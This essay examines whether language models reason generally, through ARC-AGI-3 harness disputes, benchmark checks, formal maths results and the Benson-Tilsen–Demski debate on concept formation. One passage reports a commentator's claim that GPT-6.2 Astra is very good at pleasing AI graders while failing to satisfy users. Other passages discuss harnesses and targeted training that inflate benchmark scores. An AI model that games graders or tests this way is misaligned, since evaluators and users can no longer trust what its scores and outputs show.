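ARC-AGI-3 gives more weight to the later levels of a game. In a game with five levels, the weights are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, for a total of 15. If a system completes only the first three levels and takes twice as many actions as the human baseline, it scores 0.25 on each of them and (1 + 2 + 3) × 0.25 / 15 = 0.10, or 10 per cent, for the game. At human efficiency it would have scored 40 per cent. The score is therefore not the percentage of games won, and a system that has learned something can still score very low.

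The foundation says that people can solve 100 per cent of the games, meaning that at least two of the ten people who tried each game completed it. A typical person may not complete every game. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) used the official records of play to estimate that the average tester would score 48 per cent. OpenAI had an interest in making its models look better by comparison, but one would expect an average well below 100 when the human baseline comes only from people who finished a level.

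### Two harnesses and two scores

| Date in 2026 | Model | Harness | Score (per cent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic) | Official | 0.50 |
| 9 July | GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | Official | 7.78 |
| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | Official | 30.16 |
| September | GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | Standard | 62.7 |
| September | GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | Provider Adapter | 99.9 |

The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* originally gave Opus 4.6 a score of 0.25 per cent and put Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview first with 0.37. The ARC Prize Foundation then compared systems with the second-best of ten people. The paper's April revision uses a less demanding baseline, the upper median of those who completed a level, which probably explains the change in scores. The score of 30.16 per cent comes from ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026), which says there was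 time to test only one reasoning setting.

The July dispute between OpenAI and the foundation was about memory. OpenAI's models write private reasoning before they act. The official harness discarded this reasoning after every action, so GPT-5.6 Sol had to work out the game again each turn from a record of its moves and some brief notes. When the record passed 175,000 characters, the harness dropped the oldest part too. OpenAI reran the public games with two ordinary settings of its programming interface, one that kept the private reasoning and another, called compaction, that summarised old material instead of deleting it. The score rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent, and the model wrote about a sixth as much text.

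Neither setting includes guidance on how to play, so some of the model's earlier failure came from forgetting what it had worked out. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, Chollet accepted a similar distinction, objecting to harnesses built for the test but not to general settings that any customer can use.

By September the foundation was testing with both kinds of memory. In ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the Standard harness gives every company's model the same simple interface and carries forward only the notes that the model writes. The Provider Adapter uses the model's own memory features, which for Astra are retained reasoning and compaction. The Standard harness is better for comparing different companies' models, while the Provider Adapter is closer to how customers use the model.

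Several published comparisons mixed up these conditions. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* acknowledges that the site's own coverage had compared Astra's 99.9 per cent with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8, even though the scores came from different harnesses. The Decoder claimed that GPT-5.6 Sol "beats" Opus 5, but the 38.3 per cent score was for the public games, which are easier than the semi-private ones used for the official leaderboard.

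ARC Prize's *Results* has since listed scores of 97.72 per cent for Claude Fable 5.2, 99.09 for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 100.00 for GPT-6.2, all from November 2026. Its figure for GPT-6 is 99.95, which matches the Provider Adapter run, so the later scores probably also come from harnesses that preserve the model's reasoning. They should not be compared with the 62.7 per cent, but they do show that Astra's result was not limited to one company.

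### How far Astra's score survives the checks

Training on the actual games is unlikely to explain Astra's score. The semi-private games are not public, although the foundation accepts a small risk of leaks because it has to send the games through the companies' servers.

Lucky search is also unlikely to explain Astra's results. With the Provider Adapter and maximum reasoning, Astra took fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 per cent of levels, and 51.7 per cent fewer per level on average. A system that tried moves at random would need far more. Earlier programs had some success with search. The winner of a 2025 preview competition used a small network to predict which actions would change the picture, and scored 12.58 per cent on three hidden games. Choosing the best of several runs also made little difference for Astra with the Provider Adapter, since its scores ranged only from 96.7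 to 99.9 per cent across six reasoning settings. The setting mattered much more with the Standard harness, where scores ranged from 17.5 to 62.7 per cent.

The cost was high but does not suggest brute force. The 99.9 per cent run cost $18,817, or about $340 for each of the 55 games. Human testers cost about $13 per attempted game, plus $5 for each one they completed.

People can build a solution into the harness. The foundation demonstrated this with a harness that replayed human moves and scored 100 per cent on the public games. In a less extreme case, researchers at Duke University developed a harness on three public games. It raised Opus 4.6's score from 0 to 97.1 per cent on a variant of one game, but on another the model scored 0 with or without it. A high score with such a harness partly reflects how well its designers understood the games. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard*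 lists another deliberate example of a built-in solution, which scored 95.3 per cent on the public games.

Astra's adapter is different because it preserves the model's own thoughts and adds no knowledge of the games. Human players also remember what they were thinking a moment ago. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports the objection that rival developers can't use the adapter. That objection matters for ranking companies, but not for judging whether Astra worked out the rules.

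The weakest point is the possibility of targeted training, since ARC-AGI-3's format became public well before Astra's release and a developer could have generated thousands of similar games. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* discusses this possibility for Opus 5. On Witness, a private collection of interactive puzzles by Guanghan Ning, Opus 5 improved on its predecessor, Opus 4.8, by much less than it had on ARC-AGI-3. It stated the hidden rules of a puzzle with common mechanics before its first move, but did worse than Opus 4.8 when a game combined rules in a less familiar way. Ning says this pattern fits training on similar games, but he can't tell what data Anthropic used.

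Witness is one person's test, and a single puzzle on which a newer model did worse is weak evidence. Still, it is odd for a model to succeed at a test of exploration by stating the rules before making a move. This suggests that the model recognised a kind of game, as an experienced player would, and already had a good guess at the rules.

One of Astra's scores raises the same question. With its reasoning effort set to "none", it still got 96.7 per cent on the Provider Adapter. The foundation had warned that dense enough training could remove the need to adapt during a test, and a model that had practised on very similar games might need little reasoning. But Astra may have reasoned in the visible text it wrote before each move. That would also fit an odd result on the Standard harness, which keeps visible notes. Astra scored 35.2 per cent there with no reasoning effort and only 17.5 per cent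 with low effort, perhaps because more of its reasoning was kept when none of it was private.

### What the notes reveal

The foundation also publishes replays, which give some evidence of how a model plays. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reviews 160 replays and reasoning traces from two models that both scored below half a per cent. The much more successful Astra wrote down objects, coordinates, rules and unfinished plans in a shorthand it had made up. One note, "Turn 5: P=(24,20), empty, facing west", records the turn, the player's position, that it was carrying nothing and the direction it faced. Other notes listed a sequence of changes to mechanisms or matched each control to its effect.

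A model's account of its reasoning can differ from what produced its answer. But on the Standard harness, Astra's private reasoning did not carry over between turns, so it could pass a plan to the next turn only through its notes. The notes therefore probably helped determine its moves. They look like a model of the game, with symbols whose values change from turn to turn, which is hard to describe as filling slots in a familiar text. Astra may still have learned the method before the test. Computer programs that track the state of a game are common, so it could have learned to write them in training and then filled in the details of each new game.

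In another harness, PRO-LONG, Astra could write and run programs. For a maze game with guards, it first wrote a program to find routes, then added one for combat, one for moving patrols, and a fourth to compare its predictions with what happened. ARC Prize treats the result as the combined performance of the model and its tools, because the human testers had no such tools.

ARC Prize claims that Astra matched and surpassed people's efficiency on these games and that it represents "meaningful progress towards generalization". Greg Kamradt, the foundation's president, says in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* that Astra reached human parity on the benchmark. The foundation does not claim that Astra has general intelligence, and it said before the test began that a perfect score would not prove this. The games have fixed rules, definite goals and no randomness, while most real problems are less tidy. The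 foundation also still thinks that a generally intelligent system should be able to solve the games with the Standard harness, where Astra fell well short.

### Open problems in mathematics

Unsolved mathematical problems have no published solutions for a model to remember, so they avoid one difficulty of every test with known answers. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, used 68 such problems in a test called FrontierMath Erdős. A pre-release version of Astra solved two of them in a run with a fixed budget.

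Two out of 68 is about 3 per cent, but this differs from a low score on school mathematics because mathematicians had not solved any of these problems. Each solution is an achievement if it is correct and new. The fixed budget also makes it harder to hide a huge number of attempts. It is still uncertain how far Astra had to go beyond its training. Some open problems are hard, while others have received little attention and can be solved with a known technique. A new proof can also be assembled from familiar steps, as many human proofs are.

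In October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts written by a model it had not released. Many came with proofs in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks that every step follows from the ones before. Lean rejects text that only resembles a proof, which rules out the crudest kind of imitation. Someone still has to check that the formal statement matches the manuscript's claim. OpenAI warned that results without a formal proof could contain errors, so specialists need to read them before anyone relies on them.

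To judge the model's success rate from the figure of 722, we would also need to know how many problems it attempted, how many tries it made at each, and how much computation it used. These details matter more when proofs are formally checked, because a checker can pick out one valid proof from thousands of failures. But blind search becomes hopeless as proofs get longer. If each step has ten plausible continuations and only one leads to a proof, a 20-step proof is one path among 10²⁰. A system that finds such proofs must be good at judging which steps are promising, although that judgement could come from general principles or from a lot of practice with similar proofs.

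### Research without an answer key

Most research has no equivalent of a game's winning screen or a formal proof checker to show that it has succeeded. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions of two unpublished papers, which kept the papers' answers out of the training data. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors judged both results and rejected them. The researchers repeated one of the cases with GPT-5.6 Sol and got a similar outcome.

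Two cases can't establish a success rate, and researchers may be hard to satisfy when a newcomer tackles a question they have already answered. Both models are older than Astra. But the contrast between the engineering and the research fits a claim in *ARC-AGI-3* that reasoning models do well where their training covers the subject and right answers can be checked exactly and rewarded. Programming meets both conditions, but there is usually no exact check for whether an experiment answers a question.

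Newer models may have the same weakness. In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, the blogger thezvi wrote in November 2026 that GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but often fails to work out what its user wants, and is very good at producing what an AI grader will like. This is one commentator's reading of users' reactions, not a controlled test. If it is right, the model has learned a lot about passing checks that doesn't help it satisfy people.

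### Predictions from 2024

The 2024 essay *LLM Generality is a Timeline Crux* set out what sceptics then considered the best evidence against general reasoning in language models. It defined general reasoning as careful step-by-step thought that a system can also apply to new situations. Chollet believed at the time that language models could not do this at any size. The essay's writer was unsure, listed three kinds of failure and gave probabilities for several predictions.

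Models did badly on puzzles about rearranging coloured blocks. Their accuracy fell almost to zero when testers disguised the puzzles with random strings or with odd wording, in which one object could "feast" another. This looks like reliance on familiar wording, although the writer pointed out that people would hardly understand the most heavily disguised versions. Later that year, the reasoning model o1-preview did much better on both the plain and the disguised puzzles, and the writer added a note saying that this should shift opinion significantly towards general reasoning. The gain on the disguised puzzles matters more here, because a model that relied on a store of familiar sentences should do badly on them.

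Another failure was in planning trips and meetings, but the test was faulty. A reader found that one problem left out a travel time its solution needed. Another problem called for a 14-day trip with stays of 5, 4 and 7 days, which add up to 16 unless each travel day counts for two cities. Because of errors like these, the low scores from 2024 were weak evidence, and later scores on the same problems would be too.

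The third failure was on ARC's grid puzzles. The writer gave a 60 per cent chance that GPT-5-generation models, with the help of a simple program, would reach the prize threshold of 85 per cent, and a 75 per cent chance that GPT-6-generation models would. According to ARC Prize, GPT-5.6 has since scored 97.5 per cent on ARC-AGI-1 and GPT-6 98.5 per cent. Both scores are far above the threshold, although the test conditions differ from those in the prediction.

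The writer also gave a 75 per cent chance that models would keep improving on blocks and ARC puzzles as they got larger. They did improve, but size was probably not the main reason. According to *ARC-AGI-3*, models that answer without reasoning still do poorly on ARC-AGI-1, and progress came when developers trained models to reason before answering. Chollet's doubts about scaling up the models of 2024 have held up better than the broader claim that language models can never solve new problems.

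A fourth prediction was a 65 per cent chance that systems of this kind would do original AI research. It is harder to settle because, as the writer admitted, it had no precise test. The two rejected results are evidence against it for the models of mid-2026, but only if research must satisfy the people who posed the question.

The essay also mentions an explanation of failure unrelated to sentence forms. If a system makes an error in 5 per cent of steps, its chance of completing 15 steps without one is 0.95¹⁵, or about 46 per cent. Reducing the error rate to 1 per cent raises this to 86 per cent. A modest gain in reliability per step can thus allow a system to complete long tasks it used to fail more often than not, without any new kind of reasoning. This may explain some of the sudden rise in ARC-AGI-3 scores, since misremembering one rule can ruin a player's attempt at a whole level.

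### The accounts under strain

ARC-AGI-3 is the hardest test case for the sentence-form account. The account predicts only near transfer, but the private games were designed to share few mechanics with the public ones or with each other. To explain a score near 100 per cent, its defenders would have to suppose that training covered the relevant kinds of game so thoroughly that every private game closely resembled one in the training data. They would also have to stretch "sentence form" to include ways of describing a board and planning moves on it. Such forms would contain symbols that stand for any object in any position, which would make the account hard to distinguish from local abstraction.

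Local abstraction fits the results better, and the scores of smaller models give it some independent support:

| Model | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inkling 2 Small (Thinking Machines) | 96.5 | 81.7 | 2.55 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 1017 | 94.5 | 78.1 | 5.81 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 89.0 | 61.3 | 2.82 |
| GPT-6.2 | 98.5 | 95.8 | 100.00 |

The first three models can find the rule in almost any simple grid puzzle, but they score close to zero when they have to discover rules by playing games. A general ability to infer rules should have helped them more. But the games also require exploration and a long memory, so a model may infer a rule and still lose, and the scoring gives almost no credit for partial success.

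The strongest models may still be capable of general abstraction. The rejected research is evidence against an ability that works equally well everywhere, but it doesn't show whether the agents lacked a way of reasoning or the judgement to use it well. More games of the same kind would not settle whether the models can abstract generally. If Astra kept its score on games made after its training ended, with new controls and new kinds of goal, targeted training would become a much less plausible explanation.

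Even then, the score would not show which mechanism produced it, since Li and Webb's small networks reached equal accuracy through different mechanisms. Outsiders have Astra's replays, notes and scores, but not its network.

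## Whether general intelligence needs the abstraction children show

Nobody outside OpenAI can say what mechanism Astra used to win its games, but this matters here only if general intelligence depends on a particular mechanism. Many critics think it depends on the one that lets children form concepts without instruction. Their opponents disagree for several reasons, and the two sides don't always mean the same thing by "support".

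### Three senses of "support"

A system that generalises over enough sentence forms might need nothing else to be generally intelligent. It might instead need other components too, such as a way to form new concepts. Or it might be enough to help people build general intelligence, for instance by writing their programs and searching their literature, even if the system they built worked on other principles.

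An argument against one of these possibilities may not affect the others. Suppose someone proved that no stock of sentence forms could produce a new concept. If general intelligence requires new concepts, sentence forms would not be sufficient for it. But a generally intelligent system could still use them in conversation, and engineers could still use a language model while designing a different kind of system.

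Training on text can teach a model more than sentence forms, as the role markers in Llama's attention heads show. Someone who expects larger language models to become generally intelligent may therefore agree that sentence forms alone would never be enough.

### Language and engineering

The comparison with children can also confuse two questions. In *Steven Pinker and I debate AI scaling!*, an exchange published by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2022), the psychologist Steven Pinker distinguishes the question of whether people think and speak the way a language model does from that of whether engineers can build better AI by enlarging such models. AI might outperform people without working the way they do, much as aeroplanes can outperform birds.

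Pinker argues that children don't learn language the way language models do. He estimates that GPT-3 learned from the equivalent of 10,000 years of continuous speech, while children speak fairly well after three years. Children also need a social setting, since hearing children of deaf parents don't learn to speak from radio and television. A half-trained language model doesn't produce anything like baby talk.

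These differences are good evidence that GPT-3 was a poor model of a child, but we can infer little from them about what an engineer could build. The two questions are still related, as Pinker acknowledges, because a machine that fails at something people do easily may lack a mechanism that people have.

Pinker also thinks the engineering question is badly posed, because he considers "general intelligence" meaningless. He defines intelligence as using information to attain a goal in an environment, which implies that there are as many intelligences as there are goals and environments. Aaronson replied that if a computer simulated Einstein's brain a thousand times faster than the original, most people would call the result superintelligent, even without a definition. Pinker answered that Einstein was not brilliant at everything and that experiments would still take time.

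His objection counts against the idea that intelligence is a single thing a system can have more or less of. It is less of a problem for a definition based on the range of tasks a system can learn and do, because that definition doesn't assume that a single mechanism underlies them all.

### The concept before the word

The fullest argument that general intelligence needs childlike concept formation is in *Do confident short timelines make sense?*, a 2025 written dialogue between Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Abram Demski. Both worry that advanced AI could kill everyone. Demski initially gave a 50 to 60 per cent chance that a dangerous general intelligence would exist by about 2030. Benson-Tilsen gave a chance of under 4 per cent that the AI companies' current work would lead to one by then.

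Much of their disagreement concerns where concepts come from. Benson-Tilsen says that a person has an idea "originarily" when it arises in that person's own thinking, even if someone else had it first. On his account, children mostly don't copy the concept of a chair from adults. They come to think about chairs largely by themselves and then attach the word "chair" to what they already have. A language model gets the concept from text by people who already had it. His case against sufficiency has three premises:

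1. General intelligence requires forming new concepts from one's own experience.
2. Systems trained on text take over concepts that people have already formed, and form hardly any of their own.
3. More training of the same kind won't change this.

The plausibility of the first premise depends on what counts as a new concept. If the concept must be new to humanity, almost nobody qualifies. One reader pointed out that few people ever advance a field, and Benson-Tilsen replied that he meant something every child does. A child who works out what chairs are for uses the same ability as a scientist with a new theory, even though other people worked it out before the child did.

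On this weaker reading, the premise is reasonable. Someone starting an unfamiliar job must notice distinctions that nobody has explained, and a player of an ARC-AGI-3 game must work out what kinds of object it contains. But the concepts needed may be combinations of old ones, and it is unclear how much a system must create from nothing. Benson-Tilsen's chair example does not settle this, because he cites no experiment for it. He accepts that words play some part, and in Zhu's study four-year-olds compared objects by kind only after hearing nouns for them.

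People also learn many concepts in a way that falls between copying and independent discovery. In *Can you get AGI from a Transformer?* (2020), the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes gives the example of quantum capacitance, a concept from physics. A reader who is confused at first may understand it after a couple of descriptions, by building her own version of it from ideas she already has. Her knowledge of physics rules out most of the wrong ways to build it.

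Byrnes expected a language model to use the concept properly after reading many texts that used it. He doubted that one good explanation would be enough, and even more that the model could invent the concept itself. He thought a prompt could change the model's activity for a while, but only training could add the concept permanently. He therefore suspected that a transformer alone was insufficient, though it might work in combination with other components. He had very low confidence in this when he wrote it, and in 2023 he added a notice that readers should not assume he still agreed with "all or even most" of it. Reasoning models have since weakened another of his arguments, that a fixed number of layers limits how long a transformer can deliberate.

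### Connecting the dots

Demski's main evidence against the second premise is *Connecting the Dots* (Treutlein and colleagues, 2024), which tested whether a model could infer a fact that no single training example contained. In one experiment, the researchers fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on the distances between known cities and an unknown city labelled, for example, "City 50337". One distance places the unknown city on a circle, a second usually leaves two possible points, and a third shows which is correct. The researchers left out known cities within 2,000 kilometres of the unknown one and added noise to the distances.

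They trained ten models on about 5,000 examples for each of five hidden cities. They then asked questions such as which country City 50337 is in, with none of the distances in the prompt and no opportunity to write out reasoning. Four other tasks followed the same plan:

| Task | What the training examples contained | What the model had to infer | Result for GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locations | Distances and directions to known cities | The hidden city | Named it 56 per cent of the time |
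| Functions | Single inputs and outputs of 19 functions with random names | A definition of each function | Succeeded with most simple functions, struggled with more complex ones |
| Coins | Single flips of biased coins | How biased each coin was | Low accuracy, but models trained on different biases gave different answers |
| Parity | Whether sums of hidden values were odd or even | Each hidden value, 0 or 1 | Gave the right values a probability of 80 per cent on average |
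| Mixture of functions | Outputs of two functions that had no names | Which two functions they were | Poor, but better than the baseline |

These results are hard to explain by generalisation over sentence forms. A question about the distance from City 50337 to Sydney is worded very differently from one about what people in City 50337 eat, yet the models gave the right food an average probability of 57 per cent when the alternatives came from neighbouring countries. The coin task required combining many examples, since telling a bias of 0.7 from one of 0.8 with 90 per cent confidence takes at least 122 flips. For 22 of 24 GPT-3.5 models, the probabilities the model gave were enough to identify which of these two coins it had been trained on.

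The function task also produced an exception to the reversal curse. The models were trained only on inputs followed by outputs, but they could work out an input from an output. Treutlein and colleagues suggest that the models could already invert simple functions and applied that ability here. Applying one function to the result of another was much harder, and the models did only 6 per cent better than the baseline.

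Benson-Tilsen thought the paper missed the point. As he understood it, the models had attached a new label to a concept they already had, whereas a child has to form the concept. This is clearly right for the cities, because GPT-3.5 had learned a great deal about Paris before anyone called it City 50337.

Two of the experiments partly answer him. The researchers worried that the functions were too familiar, so they trained models on additions and subtractions with large random constants, such as x + 883, and the models still did well. In the mixture task, the models had no name to attach a function to. But a model that knows addition and the number 883 can combine them without forming a new concept, and the five functions in the mixture task were all familiar. The experiments therefore show that a model can infer which of many combinations of known concepts fits scattered evidence, but not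 that it can form a concept its existing ones could not express.

Demski suspected that critics would keep redefining creativity as whatever machines could not yet do. Even a calculator goes beyond what people have written down if it multiplies two numbers nobody has multiplied before, so there has to be some standard for which extensions count. Benson-Tilsen said he would change his mind if a system came up with interesting concepts by itself, even if people already had them. His example was Cantor's diagonal argument, which proves that no list can contain all the real numbers.

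Later work has added evidence but has not answered this objection. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) groups the experiments with a finding that models can describe behaviour they were trained to show, even though nobody described it to them. There too, the models infer a description in familiar terms from many examples.

### What impressive behaviour shows

In an earlier essay, *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk*, Benson-Tilsen argued that people rightly concluded from language models that engineers had built something surprisingly general. He argued that they should also have concluded that fluent conversation requires less general intelligence than they had assumed. He calls this second conclusion the missing update.

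A calculation with invented numbers shows how much it could matter. By Bayes' rule:

new odds = old odds × (probability of the behaviour if the system is general ÷ probability of the behaviour if it is not).

Suppose someone gives a system a 1 per cent chance of being generally intelligent. She thinks a generally intelligent system would have a 90 per cent chance of explaining advanced mathematics fluently, and any other system a 1 per cent chance. A fluent explanation then raises her estimate from 1 to about 48 per cent. If she instead thinks any other system would have a 50 per cent chance, the same explanation raises her estimate to only about 1.8 per cent.

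She needs a reason to make that change, and Benson-Tilsen offers one based on how uneven the models' abilities are. When a person talks well about category theory, an abstract branch of mathematics, listeners can infer that the person will recognise the same structures elsewhere and can modify them. He thinks this inference fails for language models because their training favours tasks that are short, easy to score and well represented in the data, whereas evolution selected for whatever helped over an entire life. Most benchmarks consist of the same kinds of tasks that training favours, so in his view even a very high score is weaker evidence than it seems.

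Demski's experience supported this. Language models answered his textbook questions about category theory well but made basic mistakes when he asked them to apply it in a slightly new way. When he asked for a proof of a new theorem, they often assumed what they were supposed to prove. He had not tried reasoning models on the applied questions, but he had seen them make the same mistake in proofs. OpenAI's formally checked proofs of 2026 show that this mistake is no longer general.

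People can also use the missing update to explain away any success. Benson-Tilsen reduced that risk by listing things he thought language models probably wouldn't do in the next few years: come up with many mathematical concepts as interesting as those of human mathematicians, do insightful science on their own, or match the models of the time with 300 times less training data. (He later thought he should have said 1,000 or 3,000.) A new proof does not refute the prediction about mathematics, because mathematicians can prove a new theorem with concepts they already have.

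Demski accepted part of the argument. He had not expected machines to converse so well with so little understanding. But he thought this could be because conversation needs less intelligence than people had assumed, or because the missing abilities will come later, as many improvements to aeroplanes came after the first ones.

In a 2022 reply to Marcus, Alexander drew a different lesson from similar surprises. In 1979 the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter predicted that a machine able to beat a chess grandmaster would also be able to get bored with chess and prefer poetry. IBM's Deep Blue, which eventually beat one, could not even play draughts. People had repeatedly underestimated what AI could do without general intelligence, so Alexander thought they should be less confident about its limits.

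His history also supports the missing update, since chess turned out to require less intelligence than Hofstadter thought. The two arguments are compatible. Failed predictions are a good reason to distrust anyone who declares that a task needs real understanding, and a machine's success at such a task is only weak evidence that it has that understanding.

Alexander also argued for sufficiency, though he was only about 50 per cent confident in this part. Marcus believed that GPT-3 lacked a separate ability to model the world. Alexander thought that people's models of the world were deep layers of pattern-matching, which a large enough network might also develop. He gave Marcus's questions to a five-year-old, who got 73 per cent right, compared with 63 per cent for GPT-3. He argued that the child made mistakes even though no part of her brain was missing. But he tested only one child, and two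 systems can get similar scores in different ways. If Alexander is right about the brain, the same kind of training could produce sentence forms first and abstractions later. That would support the view that the training is sufficient, but not that sentence forms alone are.

Alexander cited the psychologist A. R. Luria's interviews with Uzbek peasants as evidence that people acquire logic from their culture. Luria told one man that all bears are white where there is always snow, and that there is always snow in Novaya Zemlya. Asked what colour the bears there were, the man said that he had seen only black bears and would not talk about what he had not seen. Alexander took this as a failure of abstract reasoning. But the man added that he would believe an old person who had seen a white bear there, which sounds more like a general rule about evidence than an inability to follow rules.

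### People who are not concentrating

Alexander also cited Sarah Constantin's essay about GPT-2, *Humans Who Are Not Concentrating Are Not General Intelligences*. GPT-2's samples seemed normal when she skimmed them, but when she read them carefully, she found a unicorn with one horn in one sentence and four in the next, and a morning that turned into dusk. Some of her acquaintances could not find anything wrong even when she asked them to look.

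She connected this with the economist Robin Hanson's experience of marking student essays. Hanson thought the median student mostly learned which words go together. Most students got an exam question wrong when these associations suggested the wrong answer. Such questions are close to the test for sentence-form generalisation, because the familiar form suggests a different answer from the meaning.

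Constantin's observation supports both sides. If people rely on sentence forms for polite conversation and much of their reading, a machine with only sentence forms could do a large part of what people do, and sentence forms would be an important component of general intelligence. But her title also implies that people are general intelligences when they concentrate. She could switch from skimming to careful reading and notice the extra horns, whereas a system with only sentence forms would have no other way to read.

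Her evidence is informal. She said she could not tell from casual conversation how intelligent someone was, and when a few readers disagreed, she replied that she had probably overestimated how universal her experience was. She also believed in 2019 that effortful attention and explicit reasoning were mostly beyond machine learning. Reasoning models now do something that looks similar when they write out steps and correct them, which makes it harder to cite this difference as a limit of current systems.

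### What predicting text demands

Yudkowsky pointed out in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023) that predicting a text can be harder than writing it. He was disputing the claim that a system trained to predict human writing can't become more intelligent than the writers, which is a common argument against the sufficiency of generalising over sentence forms. In one of his examples, a web page lists products of two primes, each followed by the two primes. The writer only has to multiply 89 by 97 to get 8,633, but a reader who has to predict what follows 8,633 must factor it, which becomes extremely difficult when the primes are large.

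Similarly, people make errors without trying, but predicting which errors a particular person will make requires knowing a good deal about how that person thinks. Yudkowsky concluded that the training task is harder than being human and does not limit a model to human intelligence, though he did not think GPT-4 had reached human intelligence.

He is right about the task, but a network may not learn everything that would reduce its penalty. It has limited capacity and will usually reduce the penalty more by learning common patterns than by learning to factor huge numbers. One reader imagined a game of rock, paper, scissors in which a player receives the opponent's move in advance, in a code that is practically impossible to break. Playing perfectly would require breaking the code, but a player who ignores the message will still win a third of the time. We can therefore infer little about an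 ordinary player's ability from the difficulty of perfect play.

In a comment on the essay, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano agreed that such a system could eventually become much smarter than people. He asked whether a model does its most useful thinking in order to predict what a person would say, or by predicting what a person would say. A model asked how a news story will end could analyse the events itself, or it could predict how a person would reason about them and follow those steps. If it mostly does the latter, its concepts largely come from people.

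Benson-Tilsen argued that training on text doesn't give a model what it needs to learn how people discover things. Mathematicians, for example, publish finished proofs and leave out most of their false starts and abandoned ideas. Demski agreed that text reveals little about the inner workings of the mind, but he expected later training to supply some of what was missing. Training on text limits a model to what people can write in large amounts. Training on people's ratings of answers raises that limit to what people can recognise as better, and rewarding answers that a program has checked raises it to whatever a program can test. Demski also thought that, to keep improving at proofs, a model would eventually have to invent abstractions while reasoning. This is plausible for proofs, but a program can't easily check whether a new concept is worth having.

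### Doing without new concepts

Demski also doubted that the limits of current models were permanent, and cited the BabyLM competition as evidence. He had once thought that transformers needed so much text because they could not represent human concepts and had to memorise many cases instead. He changed his mind when models reached about GPT-2's level with roughly as much data as a child gets. Benson-Tilsen replied that GPT-2's level was still much worse than a child's. Demski answered that the projects had small budgets. The competition's results are weak evidence about forming concepts, because they mostly concern grammar, and even there children seem to learn some patterns faster than the models do.

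He also noted that larger models learn more from the same data and that existing models are smaller than a human brain, so their limits might disappear with size. Yet he gave at most a 10 per cent chance that larger training runs alone would produce superhuman AI by 2030.

Demski then questioned whether a powerful system needs new concepts at all. A language model could memorise what people know and combine it step by step, approaching everything that follows from that knowledge, which he calls its deductive closure. If the model also added whatever it could infer from examples, as in the experiments with hidden cities, and repeated the process, the result would be an "inductive closure". A system that got far enough could outperform experts on most questions using only concepts people already have.

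This is a serious argument for sufficiency, although combining knowledge reliably over many steps takes more than sentence forms. The main difficulty is that almost everything that can be reached by combining knowledge is useless. Pinker made a related point to Aaronson about scientific theories, whose number grows exponentially with their complexity. If each step allows ten plausible continuations, a system that is a thousand times faster can search only three steps further in the same time. It needs good judgement about where to search, which people often get from a new concept.

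The claim about automated research uses "support" in the third sense. Demski thought that AI research had always had more ideas than people could implement. A professor's plan might take generations of students 30 years to carry out, and Demski imagined AI reducing this to a few weeks. People would still supply the original ideas, but they could test them much faster, which might lead to better ones.

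Benson-Tilsen agreed that AI could speed up the relevant research but doubted it would more than double the pace. He believes general intelligence requires deep insights that most researchers never have, and that the companies are not working on them. In his analogy, carriages with two, four and eight horses do not show that enough horses could pull a skyscraper. Vehicles became far more powerful only after people had invented other technologies.

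How much faster research could go depends largely on how much of it consists of waiting for ideas. If AI makes implementation 100 times faster and leaves everything else unchanged, then:

speed-up = 1 ÷ (share of time spent waiting for ideas + share spent on implementation ÷ 100).

Research goes about twice as fast if ideas take half the time, and about nine times as fast if they take a tenth. Nobody knows the real shares, and neither man offered an estimate. In 2026, agents did all the engineering on two research questions, but the original authors rejected their results. Those agents were also much better at implementation than at the rest of the work.

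Another participant in their discussion compared the debate to a game of whack-a-mole, because Demski could suggest a remedy for every shortcoming that Benson-Tilsen named, but new shortcomings might keep appearing from a common source. Demski replied that researchers trying to make AI more capable can fail and try again as often as they like. Some readers thought the source was that a model's weights stop changing after training and that it has no long-term memory. Benson-Tilsen also rejected this. He compared it to expecting a bridge to stand because nobody can see a reason for it to fall, and he saw no better reason to think that adding memory would be enough.

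By the end, Demski had lowered his probability of general intelligence before 2030 to about 30 per cent. He said it would require AI assistants capable of real innovation, which would have to come from one or two major changes in training, or from larger models that reached that point before the money ran out. Benson-Tilsen still wanted evidence that current models were even slightly creative.

### What turns on the answer for alignment

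For Benson-Tilsen, the argument matters mainly because it affects how much time there is to solve alignment, the problem of making an AI system pursue what people want it to pursue. In *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk*, he gave a 3 to 10 per cent chance that general AI would arrive within 10 to 15 years, and a median date of about 2075. He thinks alignment is too hard for anyone to solve within five years. He therefore wants more people to work on projects that would help only after 20 or 50 years, including ways of making people more intelligent.

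His argument for such projects does not require everyone to accept his dates. If all funders believe that AI will arrive within ten years, each will support the few projects that look best on that assumption. Slower projects then get nothing, even if everyone thinks AI could arrive later. Demski, who expects AI sooner than he does, agrees that companies should stop trying to build such systems.

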